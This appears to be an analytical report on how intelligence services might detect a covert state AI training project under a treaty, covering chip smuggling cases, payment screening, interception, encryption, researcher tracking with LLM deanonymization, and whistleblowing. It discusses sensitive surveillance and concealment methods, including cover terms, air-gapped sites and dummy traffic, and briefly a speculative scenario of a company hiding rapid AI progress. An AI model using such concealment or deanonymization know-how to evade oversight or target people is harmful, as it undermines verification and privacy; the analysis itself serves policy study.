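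Open records can also overstate what a country has. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* summarises a Bloomberg investigation of Chinese investment documents and tenders. The documents named H100 and H200 chips, about 80,500 of them for one state-owned site in Yiwu County, Xinjiang. Two senior officials from the Biden administration thought all of China had closer to 25,000 such chips, and there was no direct proof that the planned ones had arrived. A permit records only what someone intends to build, but it gives the collector a place to photograph, which a customs entry seldom does.

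### Trackers, false labels and dummy servers

American investigators have also secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips, Reuters reported in August 2025. They tracked only selected shipments already under investigation, according to *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), The Nation Thailand's version of the Reuters story. Crouse (2025), in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*, adds that investigators hid the trackers in the packaging and sometimes inside servers from Dell and Super Micro. Reuters could not determine how often investigators used trackers.

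A tracker hidden in a shipment shows where the goods go even if the invoice is false, and it may lead investigators to the building where the chips end up. But investigators need a reason to suspect the shipment and a chance to open it, so trackers are much more useful for confirming a suspicion than for discovering smuggling. Smugglers who unpack the goods to change the labels may also find the tracker. If a state takes chips directly from a domestic factory, a foreign intelligence service has few opportunities to plant a tracker.

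Prosecutions since then have shown which records smugglers falsify. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of Super Micro, over the alleged diversion of servers worth $2.5 billion. The Justice Department's announcement, republished by the Maryland intelligence centre MCAC as *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, mentions false documents and dummy servers staged to mislead inspectors. In a Florida case, four people used a sham company to send 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand, according to TechRepublic's *Banned Nvidia AI Chips Keep Reaching China Despite US Crackdown*. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) reviews press interviews with sellers who had relabelled shipments as tea or toys.

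Payments are harder to disguise than labels because the seller has to receive the money. In October 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns the Californian computer reseller EarthMade. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that EarthMade allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies are normally paid to move computers and have little reason to buy so many. Software that compared each payment with the payer's line of business could have flagged these transfers within days.

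The arrest came two years after the last of them. Megaspeed's case also moved slowly. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), monitoring for chip diversion led the Commerce Department to open an investigation in 2024, but investigators didn't request Nvidia's sales records until May 2025. Prosecutors can build a case years after the event, but a collector enforcing a treaty has less time because the secret site could finish a forbidden run in under a year.

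### What banks' experience suggests

For decades, banks have searched payment data for criminals, so anti-money-laundering work is the closest large-scale test of what machines can find in such data. A bank's software flags unusual transactions, staff review each alert, and the bank reports to the government any transactions that still look suspicious. Older software applies fixed rules, such as flagging repeated cash deposits just below a reporting limit.

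Graph methods examine the network of payments around an account. A single transfer of $9,000 may look ordinary, but it looks suspicious if 30 accounts each send that amount to the same company and the company forwards the total abroad the next day. A graph neural network learns such patterns by repeatedly combining each account's data with that of its neighbours. Language models compare invoices with payments, search foreign news for a customer's name and draft the explanation that a human reviewer checks.

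In 2019, researchers at IBM, MIT and the blockchain company Elliptic measured how much network data helps to identify illicit Bitcoin transactions, using a set of about 200,000 transactions. A standard classifier that used only each transaction's own details found 61% of the illicit ones, and 80% of its alerts were correct. With data about neighbouring transactions added, it found 67%, and 96% of its alerts were correct. A graph neural network did worse than this simpler method. All the models failed badly after the closure of a large criminal marketplace changed how the money moved.

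Ordinary banking produces far more false alarms. People in the industry commonly estimate that 90 to 95% of alerts from rule-based systems are false. Google reported in 2023 that its machine-learning system had found two to four times as many confirmed suspicious cases at HSBC, with over 60% fewer alerts. If 5 of every 100 old alerts were correct, the new system would produce 10 to 20 correct alerts out of fewer than 40. These figures come from the vendor, however, and "confirmed" means that the bank found the activity suspicious, not that a court convicted anyone.

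Banks often use "false positive rate" to mean the share of alerts that are wrong, which differs from the false-alarm rate, the share of innocent cases that a method flags. Suppose a bank with 5 million customers investigates alerts on 20,000 of them in a month, and 95% of the alerts are false. It has flagged 19,000 innocent customers, a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%. If a collector applied the same rate to a million trading companies, of which 20 were buying for a covert project, it would get about 4,000 false alarms and at most 20 correct ones.

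### When the buyer owns the bank

A state's covert project would be much harder to find through payment records than a money launderer. Anti-money-laundering rules work because private banks report their customers to a government that wants to catch launderers. In China, for example, the state owns the largest banks and could tell them not to report the project's payments. It could also avoid payments almost entirely by having one ministry transfer chips, land and electricity to another.

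It could also classify the budget. The United States spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project and told only a few members of Congress what the money was for. The secret site's chips would cost a little over $3 billion, or just over 1% of China's declared annual defence budget, so a foreign analyst couldn't find the spending by looking for a gap in the published accounts.

These differences also make Epoch AI's assumed detection rate for chip diversion less reliable, because it draws on estimates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Tax evaders and fraudsters face auditors who are trying to catch them, whereas a state project's auditors work for the project's owner. Training software on past cases is also a problem, because nobody has a collection of confirmed covert AI projects.

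Financial surveillance remains useful when a project buys from abroad, because dollar payments usually pass through an American bank and foreign suppliers keep their own invoices. A state that needs smuggled Nvidia chips or foreign memory must therefore leave records outside its control, as Hao Global's customers did, though it may leave no such records if it uses domestic chips.

### Merging everything into one network

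Some people want to extend the anti-money-laundering approach to AI as a whole. A proposal that circulated in 2026 would use a single system to combine public data on company ownership, server imports, building permits, electricity and water use, and job advertisements with public satellite images. The aim would be to detect hidden data centres or training runs by connecting fragments that look harmless separately.

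The proposal is at an early stage, and nobody has tested such a system against hidden sites. It is technically plausible, since language models can already extract names and addresses from millions of documents. Coverage is a bigger obstacle because the most convenient public databases of building permits, grid connections and water discharges are American. The system would therefore work best on a country whose data centres analysts can already map fairly well. For a closed country, an intelligence service would have to steal many of the equivalent records.

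Records from different organizations can agree because they share a source. If a shell company gives the same false description of its business to the land registry, the customs service and the utility, merging the three records doesn't make them independent. An AI analyst that counted them as three separate confirmations would become more confident in the false description.

The merged data might help most where paperwork is missing. Suppose satellite images show a new building with a 100-megawatt substation, but no permit, tender or company registration matches it. That would be a good reason to look more closely, although military bases and other secret facilities would also lack matching records. A careful operator would create the missing paperwork by registering, say, a cold-storage company with a director and several years of accounts. The AI analyst would then need to check whether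 that company had ever bought refrigeration equipment or shipped any food.

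## Intercepted communications

A covert AI project posing as a cold-storage company can file convincing accounts, but its staff still have to talk to one another. Suppose a technician at the site leaves a colleague a voice message in a regional Chinese dialect, complaining that the pumps in hall three have failed again and the run has lost two days. A foreign intelligence service that understood the message would know that the building holds computers and that they are working on one long job. Overhead images can't establish the second point. But the message has to pass through eight stages before anyone can act on it.

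| Stage | What the service has to do | Main limit without AI | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Copy the message from a cable, radio link, phone company or device | Physical and technical reach | Little, except by finding software flaws |
| Storage | Keep the copy until somebody needs it | Cost of disks | Helps choose what to keep |
| Decryption | Recover the readable message | Keys and mathematics | Uncertain |
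| Transcription | Turn speech into text | Number of listeners | Removes most of the limit |
| Translation | Put the text into the analyst's language | Number of linguists | Removes most of the limit |
| Selection | Pick the message out of millions | Analysts' time | Removes most of the limit |
| Interpretation | Work out what "hall three" and "the run" mean | Expertise and context | Helps if the service has the context |
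| Report | State what the message shows, and how firmly | Writers' time | Saves labour but adds errors |

To see how the stages interact, suppose the project's staff send 100,000 revealing messages in a year, the service copies 5% of them, and it can decrypt 2% of those copies. That leaves 100 readable messages. If the linguists get through 1% of their material, they will see about one of the 100. An AI analyst could read all 100, but the other 99,900 would remain out of reach. If the operator then moved its staff's conversations to a network the service can't tap, the service would have no messages to read, however fast it could read them.

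### How much agencies collect and read

In a rare disclosure in 2013, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, estimated that the internet carried 1,826 petabytes of data a day. The agency said it touched 1.6% of that, or about 29 petabytes, and selected 0.025% of what it touched for review, or about 7 terabytes. Much of the rest was video and other material of no interest, so the agency missed a smaller share of the useful intelligence than these percentages suggest.

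The FBI's backlog is more significant because the bureau had already chosen whom to monitor. In 2009 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had not reviewed about 1.2 million of the 4.8 million hours of audio it had collected for counterterrorism and counterintelligence since 2003. Linguists may also translate material too late. On 10 September 2001 the NSA intercepted an Arabic message saying that the next day was "zero hour", but did not translate it until 12 September.

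Intelligence agencies have since come to store far more audio than any staff could hear. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, part of a 2025 investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reports that Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the NSA, set out to store "a million calls an hour" on Microsoft's cloud. If a call lasts three minutes, that is 50,000 hours of audio every hour, and the unit would need 50,000 people listening at all times to keep up. Leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, which would take one person working full time 100,000 years to hear.

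The total covers the whole Israeli military, and +972 Magazine could not tell how much belonged to Unit 8200. Microsoft said it had not known of any surveillance of civilians, and the Israeli military denied that Microsoft stored or processed its data. Amnesty International later said that Microsoft had reportedly ended some of the unit's use of its cloud storage.

### Language models in intelligence agencies

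Unit 8200 has also used intercepted calls to train its own language model. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, another joint investigation from 2025, reports that OpenAI had refused to allow its model in the unit's internal, offline system, and that existing models handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects the unit records. One source said the training data came to 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. Even calls of no intelligence value were useful, because transcripts of everyday spoken Arabic hardly exist online. The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether anyone had deployed it.

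Smaller models already did much of the routine work, transcribing calls, translating them into Hebrew and searching them for keywords. This let commanders who knew no Arabic go through raw intelligence without waiting for the unit's language centres. A collector interested in Chinese data centres would face a similar problem with dialects and technical slang, and might have far fewer recordings to learn from.

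American agencies rely more on commercial models. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a republished New York Times article, reports that AI has been particularly valuable for finding intercepts that analysts had overlooked. A shortage of computing capacity had kept the NSA and the CIA from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. In May 2026 the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the intelligence agencies, nearly three times the cost of the secret site's chips. Congress still had to approve the money, but the administration was already redirecting $800 million to get computing capacity sooner.

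The NSA used a model from Anthropic instead, even though the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain threat. Parts of the agency lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). By September the agency's cybersecurity chief was predicting that AI would do tasks that take days or weeks "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). Less is public about the CIA, though +972 Magazine mentions that the CIA has built a tool similar to ChatGPT for analysing open sources.

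### Errors in transcription, translation and summary

In 2016, Microsoft researchers found that their system matched professional transcribers on recorded English phone calls between friends and relatives. The system got 11.0% of the words wrong and the professionals got 11.3% wrong. Recording quality makes a bigger difference than that gap. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, got 2.7% of words wrong when people read books aloud but 36.4% wrong in meetings recorded with a distant microphone. Newer systems do better, but intercepted speech is often noisy, in dialect, and from people who may not want anyone to understand them, according to an article on the European forum about:intel.

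Translation accuracy depends heavily on the language. In a 2021 study of hospital discharge instructions, Google Translate kept the overall meaning in 94% of the Spanish translations but only 55% of the Armenian ones. AI summaries tend to overstate. A 2025 study of nearly 5,000 AI summaries of scientific work found that several leading models of the time broadened the findings in 26 to 73% of cases. A summary of an intercepted message could make a similar error by reporting "the run has lost two days" as "the site is training a prohibited model".

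All of these systems are older than today's best models, and intelligence agencies don't publish comparable figures for real intercepts. A human linguist can fairly easily correct errors in messages that the AI analyst selects by listening to the original recording, but nobody will check the messages it discards. Repetition offers some protection. At an error rate of 11%, a name that comes up five times would almost certainly be transcribed correctly at least once if the errors were independent, but often they aren't. A system that has never encountered a project's name may get it wrong all five times.

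### Encryption

For a typical private message, a symmetric cipher scrambles the text with a secret key, and public-key cryptography lets the two devices agree on that key over a line that others can tap. With end-to-end encryption, only the two devices hold the key, so an intelligence service that copies the message from a cable gets what looks like random data. A common key length is 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need more than 10 trillion years to try them all.

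To read encrypted messages, an intelligence service has to find a weakness in the mathematics, steal the key, or break into one of the devices. An AI analyst can't get around this by reading more carefully. Whether AI can find weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption became a public question in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

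American security agencies said much the same. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes a statement that the discoveries affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but pose no "immediate and widespread threat". *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that outside experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies believe they plausibly could crack modern encryption with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause work on this, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them did.

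A breakthrough in decryption would help a collector most with messages it has already recorded. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to unlock later. American agencies could do the same. If a service had copied a project's encrypted messages for three years and then learned to decrypt them, the AI analyst could search them to work out who planned the site and where it is, although the forbidden training run might be over by then.

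The opportunity may not last for future messages. Governments and companies are moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics to resist quantum computers, and Anthropic says the newly found weaknesses don't affect the American standards for it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish converting their own systems in the first half of 2027. The federal government's deadline is 2030, brought forward from 2035 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Anyone planning a covert project can also read the public warnings, and a state that signed a treaty in 2029, as in *AI 2040*, could have converted its systems before signing.

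The new standards may have weaknesses too. Otto describes separate research in which Anthropic weakened the mathematical case for two of these standards but found no practical way to break either. Anthropic says that work is unrelated to the flaws in the joint statement. A collector therefore can't plan on reading a careful state's encrypted messages, though an operator can't be certain they will stay unreadable.

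Exploiting software flaws is more promising. An intelligence service that breaks into a phone can read messages before the phone encrypts them or after it decrypts them. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes Anthropic's Mythos as so good at finding and exploiting such flaws that the company first shared it with only a few government agencies, banks and other firms. Exploiting these flaws is the only way better AI could substantially improve access to communications as well as analysis of them.

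The operator can also use AI to find and fix security flaws, and a state capable of running a secret frontier project probably has capable models. The operator's suppliers may be less careful. An electrician's old phone or a pump manufacturer's maintenance system would be an easier target than the site's own computers, and might still reveal what is inside the building.

### Networks with no outside connection

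The most sensitive conversations may never cross a public network. American intelligence agencies, for example, keep their own classified systems off the internet. A covert training site could do the same. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), or roughly 60 terabytes of text. A courier could carry that much on a few disks. Once the data and software are inside, a single site can train a model without exchanging anything with the outside world.

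Even isolated networks can be breached. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's isolated enrichment plant at Natanz, probably after getting in on a USB drive. But sabotage mainly requires getting software in, whereas spying also requires getting information out repeatedly without anyone noticing. AI can help write the software, but somebody still has to carry it onto the isolated network, or an informant inside has to supply the information instead.

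Splitting a training run across several sites makes it easier to detect from its communications, because the sites have to exchange results. A full copy of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, is 2 terabytes, and sending it would fill a 100-gigabit-per-second line for almost three minutes. Encryption would hide the contents but not the burst of traffic, and regular bursts between two sites presented as warehouses would be hard to explain.

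The operator could keep the line full of dummy data to hide the bursts of real traffic, but a line between two warehouses that is always full would also be unusual. The intelligence service's larger problem is tapping the line, because a private cable could run entirely within the suspected state.

### Cover terms and silence

People who expect someone to be listening can also use code names or leave out details. Britain called its wartime nuclear weapons programme "Tube Alloys" because the name sounded like dull industrial work. The message that the NSA intercepted on 10 September 2001 gave no target or method, so even with an instant translation, analysts would have learned little beyond the timing.

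AI should be better than keyword searches at noticing cover terms, because it can check whether a conversation makes sense. If the staff of a cold-storage company talk about "ovens" that overheat when they "bake" for more than a week, the words don't fit the business. An AI analyst could compare those calls with delivery records and power cuts to guess what "oven" means. The guess would be more convincing if the staff complained about the ovens whenever the building lost power. But a message could also contain unusual words for an innocent reason, or the project's operator could have planted it.

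Analysts can misinterpret even a clear recording. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, played the UN Security Council intercepted calls between Iraqi officers, including one about removing the words "nerve agents" from wireless instructions. He presented the calls as evidence that Iraq was hiding banned weapons, but investigators later found no stockpiles. The collection, translation and selection of the calls had all worked, but the interpretation was wrong. An AI analyst that started from the same assumptions could make the same mistake, and do so more quickly.

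Avoiding electronic communication prevents interception more completely than using cover terms, but it can look suspicious. Osama bin Laden's house in Abbottabad had no telephone or internet connection. American intelligence found the house by following a courier, and the missing connections then added to the suspicion because the house was large and expensive. They would have been little use for finding it, since many buildings have no phone line. A site on a military base that avoided electronic communication would attract even less attention.

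### What metadata and traffic volume reveal

Metadata is information about a message other than its content, such as who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where. Encryption usually leaves some of it exposed, because networks need addresses to deliver messages and a phone company has to know roughly where a phone is to connect a call.

Professionals have given themselves away through such records. After CIA officers abducted a cleric in Milan in 2003, Italian police found a group of mobile phones that had been active near the scene and in contact with one another. They traced the phones to hotels and an air base, and an Italian court convicted 23 Americans in 2009. The police didn't need to know what anyone had said, but they did have a time and place to start from and access to the phone companies' records.

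A few hundred phones might spend every working day at a secret site that officially employs 20 people. An AI analyst could search a whole country for such mismatches, and for phones that used to spend their days at known data centres. If the staff leave their phones at home, it could look for phones that stop moving at the same hours every weekday, although this would also pick up people who work from home.

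Phone records are a much better source of leads than of proof. They can connect a building to data centre technicians, but they can't show whether those technicians are training a model. A foreign service would also have to steal the records from companies in the suspected state, so unless it has already broken in, the main constraint is again obtaining the data.

### The cost to bystanders

A service can't tell which messages concern a covert project without examining them, so searching everyone's communications means examining innocent people's messages. Some of those people may come under suspicion. about:intel describes Skynet, an NSA program that used phone data from 55 million people in Pakistan to look for terrorist couriers. It flagged Ahmed Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist who reported on the Taliban and al-Qaeda. Like a courier, he travelled a lot and communicated securely. If such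 a program wrongly flagged one person in 10,000, it would flag 5,500 innocent people in a population of 55 million. In a search for covert AI projects, the people wrongly flagged might be engineers at lawful data centres or researchers who value their privacy.

Intelligence agencies can reply that machine filtering exposes fewer people's communications to human analysts. A keyword search for "cooling" would send linguists thousands of calls complaining about broken air conditioners, whereas an AI analyst could discard those calls without any person hearing them. American rules partly reflect this reasoning. They don't count data as "collected" if the data only pass through a system, or if someone views them without saving or using them, so an agency can filter out irrelevant material before the rules on collected data apply.

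about:intel rejects the idea that surveillance matters only when a human looks. In its account, the European Court of Human Rights supports the view that automatic collection and storage already violate privacy. People may also censor themselves if they know that a machine analyses everything they say, and staff still have to look at real data to test and adjust the filters.

The strength of the agencies' reply depends on what happens to the rejected messages. If the service deletes them at once, machine filtering does spare most people. Unit 8200 instead used cloud storage to expand its archive from the calls of tens of thousands of suspects to those of millions of people. Sources in the unit told +972 Magazine that language models had significantly increased the number of arrests in the West Bank, partly because commanders could pick from ever-growing lists of suspects. Automating the reading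 led the military to act against more people, which is the opposite of what the agencies' argument implies.

In the United States, the main legal dispute is about training models on intercepts. Executive Order 12333 (1981) and its guidelines govern how intelligence agencies collect, keep and share information, particularly about Americans. In November 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued interim guidance applying those rules to AI. Under the guidance, an agency that buys a commercial model hasn't "collected" the model's training data, provided it can't access the original data. But if the agency trains the model further on information the rules cover, it must follow the rules on keeping, searching and sharing that information.

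Feldman argues in *The Collection Fallacy* that these rules make sense for a database but not for a model, which learns patterns instead of storing records. For example, Defense Department guidelines generally let an agency keep unevaluated information about Americans for no more than five years. An agency can delete a record from a database, but it has no reliable way to remove one document's influence from a trained model without retraining it, so it might have to discard the whole model. The guidance also suggests that every prompt to such a model could count as a search of the intercepts behind it. Feldman expects cautious agencies to give up on training their own models and depend on commercial ones that they can't properly inspect.

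The guidance addresses a real risk, because models sometimes reproduce training data word for word. Feldman acknowledges this but thinks output filters, adversarial testing and privacy techniques can make the risk manageable. He proposes exempting models that pass such tests from the database rules, so the law would regulate what users can see.

The restriction may matter less for a treaty collector than Feldman suggests. An agency can leave the model unchanged and connect it to a searchable archive, then retrieve the relevant intercepts for each question. The rules still apply to the archive but are much easier to follow there. Feldman considers retrieval second-best because it can be slower and less fluent than a specially trained model. It also helps enforcement, because the AI analyst can attach the original recording to its report and a linguist can check what the technician said about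 hall three. The disadvantage of retrieval would be greatest for rare dialects and technical slang, where Unit 8200's experience suggests that an agency may need to train on the intercepts themselves.

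## Finding the research team

Whoever designed a covert training run probably had a public career before joining the project. A researcher with experience of training at that scale usually has a public record of papers, code and conference talks, as well as former colleagues. A state can stop its researchers from adding to that record, but it can't recall the copies that foreign libraries and archives already hold. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, puts the number of specialists relevant to frontier development at thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for an AI analyst to follow them all.

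### Flyorov and the missing papers

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, searched foreign journals for articles on nuclear fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on the subject for two years. He wrote to Stalin that the Germans and the Anglo-Americans must be working on a bomb, and that the Soviet Union needed its own programme.

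He was right about the Americans. According to APS News (2024), the editors of the American journal *Physical Review* withheld papers relevant to the bomb until 1946. But the silence could have had other causes. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* recounts that one group of physicists tried to restrict knowledge of chain reactions in the spring of 1939, three years before the Manhattan Project began. Physicists might also have moved to other war work, such as radar. Silence also didn't indicate a project's scale, since Germany's uranium project stayed small and never produced a working reactor.

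The Soviet government also had better evidence. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb geographies* that Soviet intelligence had reported the British and American effort soon after June 1941, before Flyorov's letter. According to Scientific Russia, the army recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943, once intelligence had confirmed the Western work. His inference was a good reason to investigate, but Moscow relied on its spies for confirmation.

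A halt in publishing would be even weaker evidence today, because AI companies keep their methods secret for commercial reasons. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, for example, left out the model's size, hardware and training method. A researcher who stops publishing may have joined such a company.

### Tracking a whole field

An AI analyst could follow code repositories, patents, job advertisements, conference programmes and professional networking sites as well as journals. It would first have to decide which records belong to the same person, then learn what is normal for that person. Someone who writes three papers a year, updates a public code library every week and attends the same conference each December would leave several gaps after joining a secret project. A gap in patents would take longer to appear, because most patent offices publish applications only 18 months after filing.

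Researchers drop out of public view too often for any one disappearance to be strong evidence of a covert project. Suppose a field has 20,000 researchers, 10% disappear each year for ordinary reasons, and a covert project recruits 200. An analyst would see about 2,200 disappearances, and only about 9% would be the project's recruits.

Groups are more informative than individuals because a project needs people who can work together. If each person independently had a 10% chance of dropping out in a given year, the chance that at least five of ten close collaborators would drop out in the same year would be about 0.16%. Two thousand such groups would produce about three false leads a year. The real number would be higher, since companies sometimes hire whole teams and a laboratory that loses its funding may lose all its staff.

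A treaty that restricted research would also disrupt normal patterns of employment and publication just when the collector needed them for comparison. Scher expects such a ban to cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10% of its previous level, though that figure is speculative. Thousands of researchers would change jobs or stop publishing at about the same time, so a state could move 200 of them to a secret site without their moves standing out. The collector would need to map the field before the agreement and then find out where everyone went.

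The state could also recruit people nobody is tracking. DeepSeek's founder has described its staff as largely recent graduates and doctoral students. Someone who joins a secret project straight from university has published few papers, so it would be harder to notice that they had stopped publishing.

### What AI can already identify

The best measurements test whether AI can identify who wrote something, not whether it can find where the writer now works. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent summaries of 338 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, with names and links removed. The agent searched the web and correctly identified 226 of the owners (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases, and gave no answer for the rest. Each search cost $1 to $4.

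Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. It identified nine of the scientists, although the matches had to be judged by hand. This test is closer to the problem an intelligence collector faces, because a leak may contain only an anonymous description of a research project.

Matching became harder as the pool of candidates grew, but not dramatically. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, with 90% of proposed matches correct, they found 68% of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. They extrapolate to about 45% among a million. In another experiment, they split Reddit users' comments into two periods a year apart. With 99% of proposed matches correct, their program matched the two periods for about a third of the users from a pool of 10,000. A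 collector could use the same method to find a researcher who abandons one account and later opens another.

The Hacker News users had linked their accounts to their real names themselves, so they were probably easier to identify than people trying to hide. If a researcher posts nothing after joining a covert project, even better analysis can't match them through their posts, but leaked code might help. In 2015, researchers matched 94% of programming-contest entries to the correct programmer out of 1,600, but coding style will be less useful for identifying people as AI systems write more of the code.

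Predicting which researchers will join a secret project is much harder to test than recognising their writing, because there is no list of known recruits.

### A team that never disappears

Suppose a laboratory of 100 people keeps publishing while ten of them spend most of their time on a covert project. One of the ten used to write three papers a year and now writes one. If papers appear at random at an average rate of three a year, an innocent colleague has a 20% chance of publishing one or none in a given year, so the drop is unremarkable. Over three years, an innocent colleague has only a 2% chance of publishing three or fewer, but by then the forbidden training run may be over. The laboratory could also add the ten researchers' names to other people's papers, or have AI systems write papers for them.

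AI agents could also reduce the number of people a project needs. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on how a company might hide very rapid AI progress, describes a scenario in which a very small team of scientists directs thousands of AI workers. The company could move junior staff to other teams, since a wave of departures might look suspicious. The AI workers couldn't leave the site, and the company could monitor everything they wrote and erase their memories.

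The essay is openly speculative, but Scher similarly concludes that once AI systems can do most of the research, a covert state project needs few, if any, human experts, though it still needs computing power. Scher also cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so the project would eventually need more chips.

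Even a highly automated covert project would need some people. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect humans to keep leading such projects and building and maintaining their data centres. Construction workers and technicians rarely publish, so a collector would learn more about them from hiring and phone records than from journals.

### Whistleblowers

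Any of these people could also report the project. Scher proposes anonymous reporting channels, asylum that extends to a whistleblower's family, and financial rewards modelled on those of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator. The commission pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher and Thiergart want channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and think a whistleblower programme could be ready within a year.

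Baker and colleagues consider ordinary secure messaging inadequate, because the state may have compromised an employee's computer or put the employee under video surveillance. They suggest that employees regularly visit an office that foreign verifiers control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a whistleblower's visit would look like any other. This could work for a declared company, but a state would not send the staff of a secret site. The visits might still expose a secret project that borrowed people from declared companies, if their colleagues there noticed the absences.

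Rewards may attract false reports, so Baker and colleagues would pay only for allegations that somebody can independently confirm. Scher also suggests sting operations in which investigators pose as recruiters for a covert project. These could make real recruitment harder, since researchers would wonder whether any offer was a trap.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that outsiders could dismiss even an honest whistleblower's warning about a secret breakthrough as more AI hype. An AI analyst would be very useful here, because with a tip about a particular building it would only have to confirm a site, not find one. If a technician reported 100,000 chips in a supposed cold store, the analyst could check years of images, the size of the substation and the company's purchases within hours. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that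 AI will make human sources more important, partly because it will fill other channels with disinformation and noise.

### How many people can keep a secret

Suppose everyone who knows about a project has the same constant chance of leaking it each year, and each decides independently. Then:

Chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − yearly chance per person)^(people × years)

The table uses an invented yearly chance of 0.1%. Except in the first row, each team size is the number of contributors that a developer listed for a well-known model, as reported by Baker and colleagues.

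| People who know | Comparable team | Leak within 1 year | Leak within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A few scientists directing AI agents | 1% | 5% |
| 287 | GPT-4 | 25% | 76% |
| 529 | Llama 3 | 41% | 93% |
| 1,254 | Gemini | 71% | 99.8% |

Replacing researchers with AI agents would therefore protect a secret very effectively, although technicians and guards who knew what the site was for would have to be added to the ten.

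The result depends just as much on the yearly chance that any one person leaks the secret, which nobody knows. In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes estimated it from three secrets that had come out, and his lowest figure was about four in a million. At that rate, even a team the size of Gemini's would have less than a 3% chance of a leak in five years.

Los Alamos, where the United States designed its atomic bomb, suggests a higher rate. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes it as a town that appeared on no map, where the authorities monitored communications and residents could discuss their work only with their closest colleagues. At least four people there still passed secrets to the Soviet Union, including the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall. If 5,000 people worked at Los Alamos for an average of two years, the rate was about 0.04% per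 person per year.

Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme, suggests a far lower rate. The Soviet Union created it in the early 1970s, soon after signing the treaty that banned such weapons, and disguised it as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. It came to employ roughly 30,000 people. American officials suspected a violation after an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected during a trip to Paris. One decisive informant among 30,000 people in 15 years is about two per million people per year, about 1/200 of the rate at Los Alamos.

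Both rates are crude. Many Biopreparat employees didn't know the programme's real purpose, and historians may not have identified every informant at either place. But circumstances explain much of the gap between them. Fuchs and Hall volunteered their help out of sympathy for the Soviet Union, and Soviet agents could meet them in the United States. Soviet weapons scientists seldom travelled abroad, and their families usually stayed behind when they did. A covert AI project in a closed state would be more like Biopreparat, so a collector couldn't count on a leak during the months a training run takes.

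### Lie detection

With a reliable lie detector, a collector could question people instead of waiting for a volunteer. In the *AI 2040* scenario, governments are confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, partly because they have lie detectors that don't exist today. The scenario's team thinks detection would be very likely without them, but is less sure. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, includes lie detectors among its "silver bullet" technologies and recommends developing them openly so that no single government can control them. Baker and colleagues advise against developing them at all because they could be abused.

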